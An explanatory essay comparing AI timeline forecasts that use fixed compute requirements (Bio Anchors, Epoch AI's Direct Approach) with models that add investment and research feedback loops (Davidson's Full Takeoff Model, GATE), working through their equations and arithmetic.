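# Fixed Compute Thresholds and Feedback Loops in AI Timeline Models

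## What the two kinds of forecast assume

An AI timeline model is a calculation of when AI will reach some milestone, such as being able to do all the cognitive work that people now do. In many of these models, the modeller estimates how much computing developers would need to train an AI that reaches the milestone, projects how much they will have each year, and finds the first year when they will have enough.

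Some modellers set the growth of computing power in advance, so AI's own progress cannot change it. Others let AI progress affect that growth, because better AI attracts more money and can do some of the research that improves AI.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model with a preset path, usually called Bio Anchors, and released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The foundation published a successor, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which kept Cotra's framework and added feedback from AI to its own development, in a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. The two models start from nearly the same estimate of how much computing advanced AI requires, but Davidson's median date is 2043, and he gives the Bio Anchors median as 2053. How much of that ten-year difference comes from the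 feedback depends on what else changed between the two models.

### Units and terms

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. (FLOP/s is a speed.) Because these totals are enormous, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. Davidson took 3 × 10^24 FLOP as the size of a run that developers had already done, and 10^36 FLOP as his central guess for training AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks. The second figure is about 11.5 OOMs larger than the first. Growth rates can also be given in OOMs, so a quantity that doubles every year grows by 0.3 OOMs a year.

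A raw count of operations misses the improvement in algorithms. Forecasters correct for it with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP of training with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. He breaks the quantity into three factors:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

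Because the factors multiply, their growth rates in OOMs simply add.

The base year affects how demanding a compute threshold is. Cotra and Davidson measure against 2020 algorithms, while Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used 2023 algorithms in its forecast, the Direct Approach. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, the same threshold is about 0.9 OOMs more demanding with a 2023 base year than with a 2020 one.

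The training requirement is the effective compute that a forecaster assumes would be enough to train AI that reaches the milestone. Davidson defines it roughly as the amount of compute with which the experts of 2020 could have built that AI, given two to five years to experiment with the compute and design a training run. Because this quantity is hypothetical, forecasters use a probability distribution, often a very wide one. Epoch AI's review of timeline models reports that the estimates behind Bio Anchors range from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP.

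Both kinds of model assume that AI has not yet reached the milestone because it lacks enough compute, adjusted for software. Davidson leaves out data and training environments as inputs, and he assumes that developers will reach the milestone by improving and scaling current methods, without a new paradigm. Someone who rejects these assumptions disagrees with both kinds of model, so comparing the two won't resolve the disagreement.

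When inputs are uncertain, the modeller runs the calculation many times (10,000 in Davidson's case), drawing new values each time. The median date is the year by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. Runs that never reach it still count, and how a modeller handles them can shift the median. Epoch AI at first reported Direct Approach dates only for the case in which the milestone arrives by 2100, then dropped that condition in January 2024. Including the runs without an arrival makes the median later, even when no one's view of AI has changed. The median of many runs is also not the same as the result of one run on best-guess inputs, because the sampling itself affects the result. Davidson, for example, discarded draws which implied that AI could already automate more than it visibly could.

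### The threshold rule

A model with a preset path and a fixed requirement is a threshold model, and in the simplest case it comes down to one line:

years left = orders of magnitude left ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Davidson does a similar calculation for the period between AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can perform all of them. He guesses that the second needs 10,000 times (4 OOMs) the effective compute of the first, a ratio he calls the effective FLOP gap. If human investment alone adds about 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing the gap takes 8 years.

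The rate can change over time. Davidson's figure starts near 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to about 0.4 once training runs can no longer use a growing share of the world's chips. If the rate varies, the modeller adds up the yearly gains until they cover the distance. Epoch AI's Direct Approach similarly multiplies algorithmic efficiency, investment and FLOP per dollar for each year, and the milestone arrives when the product exceeds the requirement.

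Economists call a quantity exogenous when its values come from outside the model, and endogenous when the model calculates them from its other quantities. In a threshold model, the growth of effective compute is exogenous, so it can depend on the date but not on what AI can do. Raising the compute requirement by 2 OOMs therefore leaves the growth path unchanged and delays the forecast date by the time effective compute takes to grow another 2 OOMs.

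In a feedback model, the growth rate depends on how capable AI already is, so the modeller has to calculate the time for each stage separately instead of dividing the total distance by one rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four OOMs in Davidson's calculation pass at 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 OOMs a year because AI helps more at each stage. They take 2, 1.7, 1.25 and 0.8 years, or about 5.75 years in total, compared with 8 years at a constant 0.5 OOMs a year. The first two OOMs take up most of the 5.75 years because AI isn't yet much help.

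A feedback model also requires an assumption about what AI can do before it reaches the milestone. A threshold model doesn't, so the effective FLOP gap is not part of its calculation. Davidson finds that widening this gap in a feedback model, while holding the final requirement fixed, makes the milestone arrive sooner, because AI able to do 20% of tasks arrives earlier and so starts helping earlier.

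A threshold model gives the same date as a feedback model if its preset trend is the growth curve from a single run of the feedback model. The two models respond differently when an assumption changes. Halving spending on chips removes the chips that money would have bought from both forecasts, but in the feedback model it also removes the help from the AI those chips would have made possible.

### Two loops

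"Feedback" covers two mechanisms. In the investment loop, better AI raises income or expected returns, which increases spending on chips and research, and that spending produces better AI. In the research loop, better AI does more of the AI research, which speeds up the next improvement. Each loop can operate without the other, since the investment loop would continue even if AI never contributed to research, and the research loop could operate in a laboratory whose budget never grew.

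The investment and research loops also face different obstacles. Turning money into chips is slow. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of a chip factory's construction to production, and its equations make compute disproportionately expensive when investors try to expand it quickly. In research, ideas get harder to find, and adding researchers doesn't remove the need for computers to run experiments. The research loop can act fast where it works through software because, as *GATE* points out, better algorithms get more out of every chip already installed, while better chip designs improve only the chips bought afterwards.

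The feedback loops reinforce each other. In the Full Takeoff Model, if rising human investment doubles the inputs to hardware research and AI automation doubles them again, the total rises fourfold. So a modeller can't measure each loop separately and add up the results.

*GATE* is an awkward case because its research input is total spending, with no separate account of human and AI labour, so AI speeds up research only through the money spent on it. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI Futures Model* (2025), describes GATE as splitting research into tasks and tracking how many of them AI can do. That description fits Davidson's simulation, but the research equations in the GATE paper contain no such tasks. *GATE* defends using spending on the grounds that money becomes a better measure of research input as AI replaces human researchers. This simplification is reasonable, but it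 makes GATE poorly suited to isolating the research loop.

### Between the two ends

Spending can still grow in a threshold model. In Cotra's Bio Anchors report, according to Epoch AI's summary, spending on training runs doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Bio Anchors is a threshold model because this schedule doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the time. In the Direct Approach, spending also rises towards a ceiling, which is set as a share of world output.

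A trend fitted to past data already includes the effects of past feedback. If investors spent more in the 2010s because AI was improving, their reaction is part of the historical growth rate. So a threshold model leaves out only changes in the strength of feedback, and a modeller who adds a feedback loop to the historical trend risks counting some of the feedback twice.

Feedback models also have many preset parts. In Davidson's model, investment speeds up once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, a point he calls "wake up", but he set the subsequent growth rates by hand and acknowledges that the model doesn't explain why anyone invests. GATE goes further in modeling investment, using a hypothetical planner who chooses the level of spending that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. The AI Futures Model includes a feedback loop for software research but doesn't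 model the automation of hardware research or the wider economy. The two structures are better thought of as ends of a range, and a model can be near one end for investment and near the other for research.

| Model | What sets the requirement | What drives growth | Loops present | Milestone dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors (2020) | Comparisons with the human brain, the genome and evolution | Preset trends in algorithms, chip prices and spending | Neither | Transformative AI: impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution |
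| Direct Approach (2023) | A scaling law, extended until AI output is hard to tell from an expert's | Preset trends, each with a ceiling | Neither | Transformative AI: change comparable to the Industrial Revolution |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | The Bio Anchors distribution, slightly altered | Human investment plus AI labour in research and the economy | Both; investment partly by hand | AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks |
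| GATE (2025) | An adjustable figure for full automation | Spending that a planner chooses within the model | Investment; research only through spending | AI that can perform essentially all tasks in the economy |
| AI Futures Model (2025 version) | An extended trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete | Compute and human labour, plus AI coding and choice of experiments | Research, in software only | Automated Coder: AI that can replace a leading project's coding staff |

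### Changing one thing at a time

The models date different events, as the table's last column shows, and that is reason enough not to subtract one model's date from another's. Automating a company's coding is much narrower than automating all cognitive work, so a model that forecasts the former should give an earlier year even if it works identically in every other way. Definitions can also change within a single project. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update describes the Automated Coder as AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, which, read literally, is a lower bar than replacing all of them.

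Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts are much closer to each other than that, but they still differ in more than feedback loops. Davidson raised the training requirement tenfold because he was dating a stricter milestone, which makes his date later. He also lowered the probability that AI needs more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%, which makes very late dates less likely. Two other changes bring his date forward without being feedback loops: he allowed more spending on the largest training run, and he let developers make up for a smaller training run by giving the finished AI longer to work on each problem. Because some of these changes make the date later and others make it earlier, the ten-year difference could overstate or understate the effect of feedback.

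Both kinds of forecast also depend on the numbers put into them. When Cotra released her draft, she said that she had worked mostly on the framework and that her estimates were "very much in flux". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, relays a finding that both she and Davidson underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. According to the AI Futures Project, the Full Takeoff Model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms. This moves the date by roughly a decade, with the same feedback structure as in 2023.

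A fair test of a model's structure turns the feedback loops on or off while holding the compute requirement, the milestone and the starting growth rates fixed, whereas a fair test of its inputs changes the numbers and leaves the loops as they are. The order of these changes still affects how much of the difference is attributed to each. An extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the milestone by two years when effective compute grows at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, but by one year when it grows at 1.0. The same change in the requirement therefore adds twice the delay if it is made before the feedback is switched on.

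## Forecasting the date when compute reaches a fixed requirement

The training requirement is the harder part of a threshold forecast, because the forecasters had no example of the AI whose arrival they were trying to predict. Cotra estimated the requirement from biology, and Epoch AI estimated it from how well language models predict text.

### The requirement in Bio Anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, so she looked for amounts of computation connected with it and called each one an anchor.

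The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^24 FLOP over its first billion seconds (about 32 years). She puts the median requirement a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, mainly because machines need much more experience than people do. OpenAI, for example, trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

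The largest anchor is evolution. Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at a typical moment, each with a nervous system about as powerful as a nematode worm's, so that together they performed 10^25 FLOP every second. About 10^16 seconds have passed since the first neurons appeared, which gives a total of 10^41 FLOP.

For the remaining anchors she estimated the size of the model and the data it would need:

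training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, meaning the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for cruder designs.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. The ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks suggested about 3 × 10^14.
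- K × P^α is the number of data points needed in training. The exponent α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.
- H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time that one data point covers. Roughly, it is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it.

Cotra calls the horizon length, H, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately after each prediction, while a model learning to master new skills over several months might need months of experience per data point. The horizon can be shorter than the task. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty minutes. Cotra therefore used three versions of this anchor: short horizons (1 second to 17 minutes),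 medium (17 minutes to 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years).

With a medium horizon, a typical data point lasts 8.8 subjective hours, or about 32,000 seconds, and requires 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Cotra's median estimate for the whole training run is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which implies about 10^14 data points, or one for every three parameters.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a horizon of years but only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. Cotra was sceptical of it because a mouse's genome is about the same size. If the anchor were right, developers could have trained a mouse-sized model to pick up new video games for about $2 million, but researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn this way.

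| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10^28, after the adjustment below |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 |
| More than any anchor implies | 10% | None given |

Cotra adjusted these distributions to account for the fact that nobody had built transformative AI yet. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft. If that much compute, or even somewhat more, were enough for transformative AI, a company would probably have found out. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and lowered the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. These changes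 removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and 10% from the short-horizon one.

The weights are judgements, and she explains them by starting from the long-horizon network as a cautious default. She gave an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough. For evolution's total or less she gave 90%, because machine learning had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used. The medium horizon got the most weight because human feedback, or splitting a long task into parts, might bring a horizon of months down to hours or days. For the last 10%, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century. (The summary by Epoch AI has the weights for short and long horizons the other way round.)

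The anchors' cumulative weight, counted from the one requiring the least compute, is 35% before the medium-horizon anchor is added and 65% after. The midpoint is therefore near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, though the distributions overlap too much for this to be exact. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, since the anchors above and below it roughly cancel out.

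### Projecting compute and finding the date

Bio Anchors has three growth inputs, and Cotra's reasoning is most elaborate for spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) quotes this reasoning at length. She expected a $1 billion training run in 2025. She noted that the largest technology firms held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and could perhaps borrow several times that, and estimated that by 2040 a company would pay about $100 billion for the compute to train a transformative model in a single run. Bio Anchors bases its two-year doubling time for spending on these estimates.

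The ceiling of 1% of US GDP was roughly $200 billion in 2020. She compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, at about 3.6% over its four peak years. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

For hardware, the 2020 version of the model starts at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025. The price of compute then halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys about a million times as much. For algorithms, Cotra started from a finding that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, because she thought a general ability would be harder to improve than performance on a narrow benchmark. Each anchor also has its own limit on total algorithmic progress,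 because she reasoned that researchers have less room to reduce a requirement that is already low.

With algorithms doubling in efficiency every three years, the growth rates in OOMs a year are:

| Input | Until spending reaches $200 billion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effective compute | 0.37 | 0.23 |

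The crossing date for the medium-horizon anchor takes a few lines of arithmetic:

1. In 2025, $1 billion buys $1 billion × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP.
2. The requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 7.9 OOMs higher.
3. Spending takes a little over 15 years to grow from $1 billion to $200 billion. By then, in 2040, effective compute has gained 5.7 OOMs.
4. The remaining 2.2 OOMs, at 0.23 a year, take a little over nine years.

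In this simplified calculation, the largest training run reaches the requirement in about 2050. The calculation counts algorithmic progress only from 2025 and ignores economic growth before 2040. Including that growth would raise the ceiling and bring the date forward by about a year.

The same arithmetic gives 2029 for the lifetime anchor, 2037 for short horizons, 2045 for the genome, 2065 for long horizons and 2078 for evolution. The requirements span thirteen OOMs, which spreads the dates over about fifty years. Each extra OOM delays the date by 2.7 years before 2040. After 2040 the delay is 4.3 years, because spending has nearly stopped growing by then.

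If spending had kept doubling every two years, the medium-horizon date would be 2046. The height of the spending ceiling affects the date much more than how fast spending reaches it. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar list Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, a single figure for a period in which she expected growth to slow. Using 2.5 years instead of 2 moves the date by only a few months, because spending still grows by the same 2.3 OOMs before compute reaches the requirement.

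According to Epoch AI, Cotra's model gives about an 8% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 across the whole distribution of compute requirements. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because obstacles such as regulation might intervene, and too low for late ones, because researchers might have found a different route by then.

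### The requirement in the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement from a measurement of language models instead of from the brain. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a walkthrough by the AI scenario research group Convergence Analysis, explains the idea through a game. A judge reads a text and decides whether a human or an AI wrote it. The better the AI imitates human writing, the more text the judge needs. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, Epoch AI treats the AI as equal to a human scientist at writing papers.

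The calculation starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that relates a model's performance to its size and training data. DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted what people now call the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is never fully predictable. The game depends on the excess loss, L − E, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the real statistics of human text.

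If developers divide a compute budget C between size and data in the best way, the formula simplifies to:

L − E = c × C^(−g), where g = ab/(a + b)

DeepMind's published exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which make g about 0.15.

Excess loss can be converted into a length of text. Take a judge who knows both writers' statistics and reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. When the text is human, each token shifts the judge's log odds towards the right answer by L − E on average. A judge who begins undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, so the number of tokens required is about:

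k = ln 9 / (L − E) ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

Human judges are slower than this. Epoch AI allows for it with a slowdown factor, φ, so that a person needs φ × k tokens. If ψ is the length of text at which the AI counts as indistinguishable, setting φ × k = ψ gives the excess loss the AI has to reach, and the scaling law turns that into compute:

required excess loss = 2.2 × φ / ψ

required compute = (c × ψ / (2.2 × φ))^(1/g)

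If the text is 10,000 tokens long and people are ten times slower than the ideal judge (both numbers are illustrative), the excess loss has to fall to 0.0022, which requires about 10^37 FLOP with DeepMind's constants. If people are a hundred times slower, the requirement drops to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Because 1/g is about 6.5, every factor of ten in φ or ψ changes the answer by 6.5 OOMs. The Direct Approach has the better-measured starting point of the two methods, but its requirement still depends heavily on φ, which nobody has measured precisely. Epoch AI has described an experiment that could measure φ, but Epoch's forecast uses a range of guesses.

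Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound because AI might do science well without imitating a scientist perfectly, or might transform the economy by some other route. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues far outside the range in which DeepMind measured it, and if the law for internet text also applies to scientific papers. It also requires that an AI able to write papers indistinguishable from a scientist's can do the science in them. That seems to me the weakest assumption, since a reader can miss a fabricated result that laboratory work would quickly expose.

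 A judge would have to check the results, and not only the prose, to close that gap.

Like Cotra, Epoch AI then lowers the probability of requirements that existing training runs have already met, the largest at the time being about 10^25 FLOP. It projects three quantities forward:

- **Algorithmic efficiency** starts from 0.4 OOMs a year, a rate measured in computer vision. The modeller adjusts this for how quickly potentially transformative models might improve, and sets a maximum.
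- **Investment** starts from the cost of current training runs and rises towards a maximum share of gross world product.
- **FLOP per dollar** follows the trend in leading chips, with an extra gain from specialised hardware that eventually runs out.

Convergence Analysis gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 using Epoch AI's default inputs, and also runs the model with other forecasters' numbers. The default inputs extrapolate historical trends, and Epoch AI's staff do not present them as their overall view.

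### Why forecasters use a fixed requirement

The calculation for Bio Anchors used eight numbers and came within about two years of the full model's median. With so few inputs, a critic can see which one led to a given date and replace it.

Most of the inputs are also things people can track. By 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar could compare two sets of forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates of actual training costs. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had predicted that the largest AI experiment would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but developers had already passed that figure. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times the latest estimate. A similar check later showed that she had underestimated algorithmic progress. Nobody can directly check the training requirement, however, until AI reaches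 the milestone.

Forecasters using a threshold model also don't have to estimate how automation feeds back into research. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes a model that includes this feedback. The two parameters that delay its predicted date most are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly automation rises as effective compute grows. METR names the link between effective compute and the share of real tasks automated as one of two key uncertainties. The other, how to measure algorithmic progress, affects both threshold and feedback models.

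### Feedback hidden in the growth trends

Past growth in training compute already includes the effects of feedback, so a forecast that extrapolates this growth includes them too, even if its equations leave feedback out. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* notes that spending on compute for machine learning grew much faster over the previous decade than Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in chips, would account for. Extending the growth of training compute as a single trend assumes that investors will keep responding to better AI in the same way.

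Cotra separated spending from chip prices, so she didn't mistake larger budgets for better hardware. But her spending forecast still includes the investment loop. As the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar quote her, the prospect of a transformative model "would provide an enormous incentive" to spend, and she expected AI companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept progressing. Both are claims about how investment responds to AI. She converted them into a fixed schedule of annual spending, which her timeline model applies regardless of what AI can do.

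The fixed spending schedule matters because the compute requirement varies so much between runs of the model. If the evolution anchor is right, the largest training run in 2040 is still almost nine orders of magnitude short of the requirement, and it is doubtful that anyone would pay $200 billion for it. If short horizons are enough, AI in the early 2030s is already close to transformative, and investors might well spend faster than the schedule allows. A fixed schedule therefore probably makes the spread of dates too narrow, because it makes the late dates too early and the early dates too late.

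These forecasts count the effect of better research tools as part of the trend in algorithmic progress. Cotra's main evidence for that trend covered image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, when researchers had little help from AI. By July 2020, Cotra thought code-completion models were slightly useful for routine programming. A trend fitted to later years includes more of this help. Suppose algorithms improve by 0.5 OOMs a year, of which AI tools contribute 0.1 OOMs. Extending the trend holds their contribution at 0.1 OOMs a year, even as the tools improve.

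### Feedback hidden in the milestone

A forecaster can also account for the research feedback loop by choosing an easier milestone. For example, the forecaster might replace the milestone of AI that can do all cognitive work with AI that can automate AI research, on the grounds that automated research would soon lead to the original milestone. If the easier milestone needs 2 OOMs less compute and spending has already reached its ceiling, the Bio Anchors arithmetic moves the date more than eight years earlier. The model still fixes growth before the easier milestone in advance. The feedback happens between automated research and the original milestone, and the model doesn't estimate how long that period lasts.

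Readers of these forecasts often make this substitution. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky interprets the Bio Anchors date as the arrival of AI that can automate scientific advancement. Epoch AI built the substitution into the Direct Approach by choosing scientific writing, because it thought software would most likely transform the world by automating science.

Cotra did the same in 2022, when she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but in the update she decided that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, since that would greatly speed up further progress. Epoch AI lists this lower requirement among her reasons and notes that she still used the same model. So the 2040 date relies on a research feedback loop that the model doesn't calculate.

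The easier milestone accounts for only part of the ten-year change. Cotra also raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18, according to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar. Her original figure had assumed an older chip, the rental prices that small customers pay, and less efficient use of the hardware. In the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, this correction alone moves the date from 2050 to about 2045 or 2046, without any feedback. She had also become more confident that scaling up deep learning would lead to transformative AI, and less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion training run by 2025, so the number of years due to the easier milestone can't be determined from the two medians alone.

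## Adding investment that responds to AI

In Cotra's schedule, spending on the largest training run reaches $200 billion around 2040, even if AI has proved disappointing by then. A modeller can make spending depend on AI in two ways. Davidson used a rule that makes spending grow faster once AI reaches a certain level of ability. Epoch AI used optimisation, which means calculating how much spending would best serve an imaginary decision-maker's goal.

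### Davidson's wake-up rule

In the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), investment grows at about its recent rate until a point called the wake-up, when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson counts a task as readily automatable if organisations would profit from automating it and could make the necessary changes within a year. He values 20% of tasks at about $10 trillion a year, so 6% would be worth about $3 trillion a year. In 2023 he estimated that AI could readily automate less than 1%.

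| Input | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | None given in Davidson's summary | About threefold a year at first, then doubling every three years |
| Labour and equipment for hardware research | 4% a year | 17% a year |
| Labour for software research | 20% a year | 25% a year |

Spending on the largest training run depends on how much the world spends on AI chips and what share of those chips the run uses. Davidson guesses that world spending on chips will double every three years, based on chip makers' revenue, how long factories take to build, and how fast countries have expanded munitions production in wartime. He assumes the share grows at a continuous rate of 72% a year, so it roughly doubles each year. Together, the two rates multiply training spending by about 2.6 a year, though he describes the pace as roughly threefold.

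The share reaches about 10% of the world's AI computing a few years after wake-up. From then on, training spending grows only as fast as total spending on chips, up to a cap of 1% of world output. In most simulations, AI can do all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high. Spending on hardware research is also capped at 1% of world output. Bio Anchors has a lower ceiling, and Davidson estimates that the faster spending makes his date about two years earlier.

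Waking up affects training much sooner than it affects research. Hardware progress in the FTM depends on cumulative research spending, and each doubling of that total doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. But if growth in yearly spending suddenly jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth. Software research responds immediately but only slightly, since raising its spending growth from 20% to 25% adds about 0.03 OOMs a year to effective compute. So most of the early effect comes from using a larger share of existing chips for one training run, and developers can do that only once.

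The rule also creates more gradual feedback, because training spending is a share of world output and AI raises output as it automates more work. If AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, training spending grows 4 percentage points faster.

The wake-up rule is easy to understand and change. A reader who thinks 17% is too slow for hardware research can enter another number and see how the date changes. The rates also come from real cases of an industry expanding quickly, so they include delays that a theory of investment might miss.

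Davidson nevertheless calls his investment assumptions "hacky", because the model leaves out investors' reasons for investing. If AI turns out to be less profitable than expected, or a government taxes chips heavily, investment after wake-up still grows at the same rate unless the modeller changes it by hand. Davidson does make one such adjustment across his 10,000 simulations. Draws with a lower training requirement tend to get faster investment growth, because he thinks spending can grow more easily from a small base.

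### The planner in GATE

*GATE* does give a reason to invest, because its planner runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines:

consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

The planner also divides the available computing power between training AI and running it. The aim is to maximise the household's total satisfaction over time:

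∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth. The discount rate β, 5% a year by default, makes later consumption count for less. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At the default, an extra dollar is worth about 63% less to someone whose consumption has doubled. The planner therefore cuts consumption today only if AI will raise future consumption a great deal.

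The software starts with a guess for every year's choices and adjusts them until satisfaction stops rising, because no formula gives the best plan directly. It plans over about 160 years and reports the first 80. In the default version, the planner knows from the start exactly how much compute each further step of automation will require.

The rest of GATE consists of three modules, which turn money into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output. The planner reinvests part of that output.

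### From money to compute

The first module has research spending raise the efficiency of software according to this equation:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is software efficiency and R is yearly spending on software research. θ scales the result, and φ sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ determines how much extra spending helps. Its default value is 0.14, so doubling research spending makes software efficiency grow 10% faster, and spending a hundred times as much doesn't quite double the growth rate. Hardware efficiency follows the same kind of equation. Growth in both slows as they approach a maximum, which for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level by default.

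The equation has no term for labour, so AI can speed up research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. The planner cannot allocate compute to research either, because all the compute goes to training AI or to running it on tasks that produce ordinary output.

The default value of λ is 0.14, the product of 0.4 and 0.35. The 0.4 describes how progress responds to extra research labour and is based mainly on data about the chess program Stockfish. The 0.35 describes how much extra research labour money buys. At that value, doubling the budget buys only about 27% more labour, which makes sense if trained researchers are scarce. If AI could do the work and a laboratory could rent as much of it as it liked, the 0.35 would rise closer to 1. At 1, λ would be 0.4, and doubling the budget would speed up progress by 32% instead of 10%. A user can choose a higher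 λ, but it stays the same throughout a run, so research labour never gets easier to buy as AI improves.

Chips are the other way to turn money into compute, and they cost more when the planner buys them quickly. If x is the amount of new computing power added in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock, then GATE's equation implies that the planner pays this multiple of the normal price:

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

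By default, a is 2 years and χ is 4. Adding half the existing stock of chips in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling the stock costs ten times the normal price. For ordinary capital, doubling the stock in a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price. When the stock of chips is growing very fast, the amount added rises with roughly the fourth root of spending, so doubling spending buys only about 19% more chips. Wear and obsolescence also remove 30% of the stock each year.

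### From compute to output

In the second module, the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, starting at 10% and reaching 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP. With the default inputs, the rise begins about 6 OOMs below that level, and each OOM automates another 15% of tasks.

The requirement comes from Cotra's estimates, but GATE defines it relative to 2025 algorithms instead of 2020 ones. The GATE paper cites algorithmic progress of 0.4 OOMs a year, which makes the same number about 2 OOMs more demanding. GATE offsets this by letting AI spend longer on each task, which can substitute for up to 2.5 OOMs of training compute. A training run of 10^34 FLOP is then enough for full automation.

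The third module calculates output from labour and capital, with labour coming from people and from "digital workers". The number of digital workers on a task is the compute available for it divided by the compute needed to match one person. GATE combines the tasks like this:

total labour = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Tᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and ρ is −0.65 by default. A negative ρ means that a shortage of one task limits the value of the rest. Suppose AI did unlimited amounts of half the tasks. Total labour would be about 5.8 times what people alone could supply if everyone moved to the other half, and about 2.9 times if nobody could change tasks. The remaining human tasks would limit output until AI could do those as well.

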